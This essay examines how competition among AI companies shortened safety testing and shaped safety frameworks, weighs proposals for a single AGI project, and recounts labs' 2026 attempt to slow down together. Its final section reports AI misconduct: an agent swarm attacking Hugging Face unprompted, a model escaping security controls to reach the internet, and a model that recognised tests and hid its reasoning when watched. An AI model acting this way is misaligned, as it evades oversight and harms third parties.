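OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to release their own. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported this in The Atlantic a year later, after interviewing current and former employees. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but by its own account, published in March 2023, it decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. As a young company without a product, it may also have had other reasons to wait. Its decision to wait didn't ease the competitive pressure on OpenAI, which didn't know about it.

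Google had also kept its chatbots from the public. In December 2022, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation, according to CNBC. The next month, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

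In April Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar". Unnamed staff also told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led Google's reviews of AI products, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns on to senior managers, and that they had chosen to run a limited experiment with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

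Google accepted a risk in February that it had refused in December, and the main change was a rival's product. The evidence includes an internal document and a named official as well as anonymous staff, so this is a good example of competition weakening a precaution. But the precaution mainly protected Google's reputation, and a chatbot that invents facts is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Microsoft presented Bing Chat, which used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, on 7 February. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that day that a race was starting. Within ten days, users had published conversations in which Bing Chat produced threats and, in one case, a declaration of love. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five exchanges. The company said that very long conversations confused the model, and that it could improve such a new kind of product only by letting people use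 it. That is a fair argument for a trial, but private testers could also have held long conversations.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. This is better evidence than most because it includes a named witness and an admission by the company. The tests seem to have begun before ChatGPT came out, in which case ChatGPT can't have caused them, but Microsoft already wanted to take searches from Google.

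### From months of testing to days

OpenAI took much longer over GPT-4 than Microsoft did. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after about seven months of tests and corrections that involved more than 50 outside experts. In a document published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it was particularly concerned that racing might lower safety standards. Forecasters it consulted had predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce how much it sped up the field, but OpenAI did not delay it.

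Seven months was still a long time for OpenAI to hold back GPT-4, then the best model in the world. OpenAI's long lead over its rivals helped, because in the 2013 race model such a lead allows a front-runner to be careful. The delay lost part of its benefit when the public got access to an early version of GPT-4 through Bing Chat, five weeks before OpenAI's own release.

By May 2024 the competition was closer. OpenAI presented its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

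The Wall Street Journal later reported, again from unnamed sources, that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference, and that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. When OpenAI published its results that August, it rated the risk from persuasion as medium. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that this was the highest level at which the company's rules then permitted a release. Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI safety team and resigned in the week of the launch, wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Unlike the Journal's sources, Leike is named, but he blamed the company's priorities and not a particular competitor.

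In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, instead of the months they once had. One of the eight, who had worked on GPT-4, said that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, complained that month that it had had relatively little time with o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The Decoder linked the reports to a new version of OpenAI's safety framework, which relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

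A safety framework is a company's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out four days after the newspaper's report and partly confirms it. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and therefore needed tests that could keep up. Under the framework, every model that might be dangerous goes through automated tests. If an internal committee wants more evidence, OpenAI adds slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI attributed the faster releases to technical progress that let it add new abilities with less training. It did not mention pressure from rivals as a reason for the change in testing, though it mentioned rivals elsewhere in the framework.

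### When a rival has no safeguards

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a High model, and during the development of a Critical model too.

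If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information that supports this claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

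Goldman and Kahn report that the clause drew criticism. The news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the clause to growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

The clause makes most sense for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, a second one adds little to the danger, and OpenAI's safeguards mostly inconvenience honest customers. The reasoning fails when the danger is that a company loses control of its own system. If each of two companies independently has a 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, so the second company nearly doubles the danger. A careful reading of the first condition should stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI decides how to interpret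 the condition.

The requirement to stay above the rival is also weak if the rival is very careless. If one company's safeguards rate 2 out of 10 and three others' rate 9, each of the three could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the careless one. If all three had such a clause and used it, the least careful company would set the standard for the industry.

The framework also lets OpenAI's internal committee consider, among other factors, the existing risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them when it decides whether a model's own safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so a competitor's carelessness could affect an ordinary release decision without any special announcement. The committee can only make recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject under the oversight of a board committee. Everyone who could block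 a release therefore belongs to OpenAI, which is itself competing with these rivals.

Vague wording gives OpenAI further discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. A dispute in 2026 supports this criticism. In February OpenAI treated a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, and safety experts accused it of leaving out the required safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only if the model can also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

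OpenAI's reading of the framework is possible, though the critics' is more natural. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but the list of safeguards beside it requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and makes no exception based on autonomy. The public dispute doesn't show that OpenAI chose its reading because of a competitor. Even so, an ambiguous rule lets a company in a hurry choose the interpretation that delays it least.

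### OpenAI's revision of 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it didn't. On 18 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might already be Critical in cybersecurity. It wrote that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and would revise the text, but it announced no change to the competitor clause. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. At the end of that month it was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

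The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August OpenAI suspended much of its work on Astra but continued the parts that met its strictest security rules. This satisfied the requirement only if those rules were good enough by then, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. A Critical model can also still be released. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company offered another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers. Restricting access to trusted people counts as a safeguard under the framework.

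OpenAI changed its practice faster than its written safety rules. Before the attack, it monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run in which a model could use tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now monitors all such runs with its more capable models, and estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could therefore run its models about 20 percent more on the same chips.

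In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that its requirements slow down releases. It introduced these precautions while Anthropic was level with it on public tests, so a close race does not always make a company less careful. A public accident and an investigation by California's attorney general evidently influenced OpenAI more than the competition did, at least for a few months.

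The law also limits how far a company can adjust its rules to its rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. The separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further than the law requires, and the competitor clause can loosen only those practices.

### Anthropic's pledge and its rivals' policies

Anthropic had made a firmer promise than OpenAI. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. But in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger and make the case for regulation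 to the US government. OpenAI adopted similar reasoning six months later.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever others do from those it believes the whole industry should take. It no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models and a plan for improving its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

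In this case, a senior executive named competition as a reason for withdrawing a safety promise, so the evidence of motive doesn't depend on anonymous staff or guesswork. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones will lead. Gan's model partly supports this, because in it restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect more from a credible commitment to go slowly, and Anthropic gave up the closest thing it had to one. Anthropic will also rarely have a significant lead, because leads at the frontier are usually short.

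A company can withdraw a promise without behaving less carefully. Anthropic still delayed its pretraining in November 2026, although it had no large lead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that Anthropic described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. The delay suggests that the company is willing to do more than it now promises. But it is less useful than a promise to a competitor deciding whether it can slow down without falling behind, because Anthropic's managers could decide differently next time.

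Other companies also make their precautions depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it applies to the entire framework and has no test for when a rival has fallen short. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model counts as dangerous if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Meta's model would no longer meet that definition if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, so the definition has much the same effect as a clause about competitors.

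xAI took another approach in August 2025 and set numerical limits. One of them allows a release if the model lies in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. A company could meet such a loose limit without losing much time to its rivals. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades from the summer of 2025 in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against reckless AI development, assessed how well companies had prepared for existential risks. Anthropic got the best grade, a D. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all failed.

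### Telling haste from better tools

Shorter tests don't prove that rivals caused the change, or that the models became less safe. If better tools let a team do in two weeks what used to take 20, and the company launches after one week, the tools account for 18 of the 19 weeks saved, but haste still cut the test in half. Someone who knows only that testing fell from months to days can't tell whether the company skipped part of the test or better tools explain the whole reduction. An update to a familiar model may also need less testing than a new model.

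Companies can also hurry for reasons other than competition. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth and "rapid model development" ahead of safety. A company could have such a culture because of its competitors, its investors or its own ambition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has found the same problem. If so, the labs may all be hurrying because of each other, or such systems may be very hard to control. No court has tested Bonta's allegations.

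Hill and Stein could estimate the effect of competition on protein research because some publicly funded groups did the same work with less concern for being first. Frontier AI has no such comparison group. The nearest substitute might be models that a company uses only internally, which have no launch date to meet. If a company tested these for longer than equally capable models it was about to sell, commercial pressure would be a likely explanation, though the company might also have been less sure that the internal models were safe.

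Companies could supply better evidence from their own records. For each model, they would need to disclose:

- the tests they planned before training finished, and which of them were complete at launch
- the hours of human work and the computing power that went into the tests, since the number of days alone hides both automation and extra staff
- every planned launch date, with the date and reason for each change.

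A researcher could then look at what companies did after a rival made a surprise announcement. If they repeatedly launched earlier than planned and left planned tests unfinished, and did so less often at other times, that would be strong evidence that rivalry was the cause. An expected announcement would be less useful, because competitors would already have adjusted their plans.

A separate experiment could show whether the shorter tests are good enough. Independent testers would choose some released models at random and examine each for several months with the methods used on GPT-4. Heidecke's defence would look sound if they found nothing important that the short tests had missed, but if they kept finding dangerous abilities in the second month, as one GPT-4 tester remembered happening, automation had not made up for the lost time. Felstead proposes that labs develop standard tests together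 and try to break each other's models, which would make results comparable between companies. He also suggests changing competition law so that they could do this without fear of prosecution.

Outsiders have begun to get some of the necessary access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems at OpenAI. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the tasks ITPro lists involves comparing test plans with launch dates, although METR or Transluce could probably do this with little extra work. The California lawsuit might also bring out such records, because a court can order a company to hand them over. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted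 messages.

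## Proposals for one shared project

Outside testers and court orders may eventually show how much less careful competition has made AI companies, but the companies would still be competing. Some people would rather have a single project build advanced AI. In the 2013 race model, a team without rivals gains nothing by skimping on safety. But somebody would have to fund and govern the project, and decide what happens to the companies already in the race.

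The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends a national project. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, propose a European laboratory inspired by CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want an international body to be the only legal builder of advanced AI. The research organisation Forethought proposes a milder version of this ban in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It models its project on Intelsat, which several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

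| | National project | European laboratory | MAGIC | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Any state that signs the treaty | United States and eight allies, then others |
| Money | No sum named | €30–35 billion over three years | Support from member states | Members invest in return for shares |
| Who decides | US government | Board of national representatives | Member states | Votes follow shares, 52% of them American |
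| Who gets access | Not specified | Everyone at first, then licensed firms or paying users | Members share the benefits | Members, and countries that stop frontier training |
| Existing labs | Become contractors | Carry on as competitors | Must stop large training runs | One or more win the contract, and the rest need permission for the largest runs |

### A national project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put its proposed AGI programme first among its top ten recommendations. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

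Neither step creates a single builder. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got contracts, they could go on racing each other with public money and priority access to chips. The commission attached no safety requirements to either step. Its plan has the urgency of the Manhattan Project but lacks the unified command, the feature that might have ended a race between American companies.

### A laboratory like CERN

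People use "CERN for AI" to mean several things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions two that would not need to be first to build advanced AI: a shared computer for any large research project, and a laboratory that works only on public goods such as clean energy and medicine.

Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, proposes a bigger project in *The Need for New "AI Telescopes"*. He objects to companies being "the first and only ones" to study superintelligence, and wants the largest computing centre on Earth, where permanent staff would work with thousands of academic laboratories. In a longer version of the essay, he estimates the cost at over $100 billion, and perhaps $1 trillion over one or two decades. CERN's Large Hadron Collider cost around $10 billion. Baldi would prefer an international project but would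 accept an American one, and he leaves open whether the project should sell what it builds.

Petropoulos and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, make a more specific proposal. Their laboratory would spend about €25 billion of its budget on data centres. It would soon need more money, because the whole budget is roughly half of what Anthropic raised when it went public and AI chips last only about four years. National representatives would appoint the director and approve major decisions by a weighted supermajority, but stay out of daily management. Two boards of independent experts would audit the work and advise on releasing models, and the laboratory would publish parts of the audits.

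CERN is an imperfect model for a shared AI project because the knowledge it produces about particles has little commercial or military value. No company is racing to build a better collider, and a country that reads CERN's papers doesn't threaten the countries that paid for them. CERN's most valuable contribution to business, the World Wide Web, began as a way for physicists to share information. Advanced AI could be worth trillions of dollars and might be useful in war, so a member state would have good reason to keep the best results for itself or to seize the project just as it succeeded. Baldi admits that his AI telescope, unlike the collider, would compete directly with industry.

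The European plan would also become less open, and so less like CERN, as it succeeded. The laboratory would publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to vetted firms, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own computers, so it would be about as closed as OpenAI by the time it built anything close to advanced AI.

A laboratory of this kind also adds a competitor to the race. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues openly propose that middle-sized economies pool their computers and researchers to match or even overtake the frontier. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Their aim of avoiding dependence on two superpowers is reasonable, but it gives these economies a reason to speed up.

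### One legal builder

Hausenloy and colleagues would outlaw any training run outside MAGIC that uses more than a set amount of compute. Cloud companies would block larger runs, member states would check on each other, and countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips. Specialised AI below the limit would stay legal.

In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for training a model. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, took more than six times that much, so the ban would have covered a model far behind the frontier. A fixed limit also gets weaker as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the limit would have to fall to a ninth within two years to cover models of the same ability. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower it over time.

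MAGIC would start by trying to build models that were no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. It would then make them more capable in small steps, and stop whenever it couldn't prove the next one safe. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is safe, so MAGIC might never get past its starting point. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone would probably accept that outcome, but governments that had joined for the economic benefits might not. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when further development was safe.

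Forethought's version is less strict. Its limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4, and a member country could exceed it with the project's permission. The project would pay existing companies to carry out training runs three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt.

The voting rules would give the United States most of the power. It would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models. Countries and companies could buy the rest, but companies would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require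 two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five allies would have to agree with the United States.

However, the other members could not reach two-thirds without the United States either. The draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, so they could not vote to enforce the treaty against the country most able to break it. Forethought therefore adds physical checks. Half the computers would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights. These checks are better than a promise, but the other half of the computers would be in the United States, where the American government could try to disable the switches before anyone used them.

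### What governments have done

No government is known to have set up anything close to a single builder of advanced AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission calls for the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. AI companies remain free to race each other, though the mission may be good for science.

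Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in July 2024 to propose a research council that would pool resources for AI as CERN does for physics, according to The Next Web (2024). The Commission has since announced RAISE, a shared resource for scientists who use AI. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. The EU also has "AI Factories" that support start-ups and academics, but Petropoulos and colleagues consider them too small and scattered for frontier work.

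In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens write that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs. Both are board members of a confederation of European AI laboratories that would probably benefit from a larger programme, but they are right about the gap. The Commission's initiatives divide computing power among many users, as the American university consortium does.

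### The case for one project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reviews the arguments for and against merging Western AGI projects and concludes that the effect is very unclear but probably bad.

The most obvious benefit of a single Western project is that its managers could delay a model without losing customers to a domestic rival. Teams inside the project might still compete, and some useful rivalry would disappear, since competing labs have a reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A government could also reduce the pressure to race without merging the labs. In Gan's model, a common rule removed most of the danger while three separate labs stayed in business. A merger therefore looks much better compared with today's race than with well-regulated companies.

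Supporters also hope that one project would get far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on safety. Suppose three equal American labs merged and put all their computers into one training run. The world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI, so tripling the compute would equal about 11 months of growth. If compute were all that mattered, a seven-month lead over China would become 18 months. The project could then stop for a year when its AI reached human level, which Forethought considers the most valuable time to pause, and still finish first.

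But China could merge its own labs in response, and the extra 11 months would disappear. The American project might also become slower and less inventive as it grew. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. And a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it hard to tell voters that the project would stop for a year. The Manhattan Project's leaders didn't slow down even after Germany was no longer a rival.

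In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that such leads last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. American models still lead by months, so he may overstate how quickly leads vanish. But his figures are a good reason not to give up precautions now in the hope that a lead will leave time for them later.

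Security is another argument for a merger. A thief who wants a powerful model can now choose the least protected of several labs, whereas a single project would have fewer systems to guard and the government's help in guarding them. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects that China would try harder to steal from it, perhaps before its defences were ready. Small criminal groups couldn't increase their efforts in the same way, so a merger would probably do more to keep models from them than from China. The government could also give several companies the same protection, or require it of them, without a merger.

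A public project might also be more accountable, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that an international project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region.

Accountability and security conflict. Petropoulos and colleagues want public reports on what the models can do and protection for whistleblowers. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep researchers in separate groups, monitor their private lives and make them sign confidentiality agreements backed by the threat of prison. These measures would help prevent theft of the model weights, but they would also discourage a researcher from telling the public about a skipped safety test.

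### Concentrated power

Forethought leans against a merger mainly because a single project would face fewer checks on its power. Competing companies sell their best systems because a rival will take their customers if they don't. A single project could keep its best system for itself or charge whatever it liked. It would also work more closely with the government than any of several companies could, so the project and the government would be less likely to restrain each other.

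In the worst case, a small group could use the project to stage a coup. Coups have always needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did the work of those people, the plotters would need fewer willing helpers. Someone at the project might also give its models a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person. Rival companies have the skill to find a secret loyalty and a strong motive to expose it, but a single project would have no equally capable Western rival to examine its models.

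One reply is that the project could be given less power by limiting it to training and testing models, while many private firms adapted them and sold access. Forethought likes this idea but doesn't think it is enough. A monopoly's leaders can drop its rules whenever they feel strong enough, without losing money to competitors as a company would if it stopped selling.

A coalition might be better. In its later note, Forethought tentatively favours an international project, partly because each government would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks. This is consistent with the earlier essay, which mainly considered a project close to the American government. Forethought still treats concentrated power as a reason to hesitate, and much of that problem would remain if the United States held a majority of the votes.

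Others reply that power will end up in one place anyway, so governments should design a good monopoly while they can. Rising costs may force some labs out, but if selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the market equally and both profit. The more serious possibility is that one company's AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute, which also counts improvements in method, as its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals could stay within about a year of the leader.

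### Blind spots, politics and excluded countries

A single project could also overlook a danger that a rival would have noticed. If each research group has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular flaw, three groups working independently would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But three groups with the same training and methods might miss it together. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

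Separate companies don't get the full benefit of this variety today, because they seldom let rivals examine an unreleased model. Each company also adds another chance of an accident. One project examined by several groups of inspectors would be safer than several projects whose builders couldn't inspect each other's work.

Politicians might also use a public project for their own ends. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that member states would favour research that helped their own industries, and cite political interference at the European Innovation Council. They propose limiting national representatives to large strategic decisions. This would protect a biologist's grant from interference better than it would protect the release of a powerful model, because releasing one is a large strategic decision.

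The most dangerous effect might be on countries outside the project. If they believed that whoever built advanced AI first would dominate the world, they would have strong reasons to race the project, steal from it or attack it. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI might help one side find the other's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. Some experts think that countermeasures would keep these weapons hidden even from a superintelligence, but a government that feared losing its deterrent might still be quicker to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also think that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project and meant to beat China could cause China to start racing.

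### When one project would lower the risk

A single project ends the race only if it includes or can bind its closest rival. The commission's programme would do neither, because China is outside it and several American companies could still compete inside it. The European laboratory would bind none of the leading labs. Forethought's coalition would invite China to buy shares, though not as a founder. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would still get a small stake, cheap access to some of the project's models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. To accept, China would have to trust a body in which the United States held most of the votes.

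The project also has to be able to stop. MAGIC has an explicit rule for this, though governments might abandon it once the benefits seemed close. Forethought's draft doesn't list continuing a training run among its major decisions, so the United States could apparently continue one alone, as long as the run complied with a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. Secure funding would make stopping easier. CERN's members commit their money for at least seven years, and a laboratory with that guarantee could report a failed safety test without risking next year's salaries.

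Finally, outsiders must be able to inspect the project, because a monopoly has no competitors to expose its mistakes. Inspectors from several countries could get security clearance and full access to the models, then publish their conclusions without revealing the project's methods. The closest rival would have the strongest motive to look carefully, which is another reason to include it.

Governments that could agree on all this might not need a single project. The treaty would already require them to detect and stop large training runs, and they could use the same powers to limit the speed of several labs. Forethought suggests a version of this in which companies stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The companies would still have reasons to expose each other's misconduct, but none could gain by going faster than the body allowed.

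## The attempt of 2026 to slow down together

The kind of central body Forethought suggests does not exist, and in 2026 the competing labs tried to slow down without one. Their leaders said openly that they wanted more time for safety work, but a company that slowed down alone could lose customers and researchers to the others.

### The summer's alarms

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei later acknowledged that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

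The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of them. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and outpace anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that the world might need more time, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down.

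The signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some of them could order their own companies to slow down, but their signatures suggest that even a chief executive feels unable to do so for long while rivals keep going.

The statement called for the option of slowing down but did not commit anyone to using it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are uncertain about the danger but accept that the companies may be right. They therefore recommend preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

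In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was extremely good at hacking. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but it did not settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, so its good behaviour in them proved little. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

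In September another internal model got past security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It alone decided when each pause would end. Both pauses followed an alarming discovery, so they are weak evidence of what a lab would do without one.

### Amodei's first plan and the White House Accord

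Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's dangers. *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV, quotes a post by Joe Benton, who had just left an Anthropic safety team. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped: if a company stops, less conscientious people take its place, and if it continues, it may help cause enormous harm.

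Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. By "pacing" he meant that companies should continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

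His plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step at once. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk did not name any policy.

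Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, relays the criticisms that Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version that outsiders couldn't check the result, and that its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's figure therefore shows that progress sped up, but not how much of the acceleration came from AI.

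Rivals could read the report too. Fudenberg and Koh expect restraint to be easier when rivals learn early about a competitor's progress and can respond. METR can supply that information, but it cannot order Anthropic to slow down.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China and other authoritarian states by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. As a precedent, he cited Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. But there is no accepted way to measure progress in AI as inspectors could count missiles.

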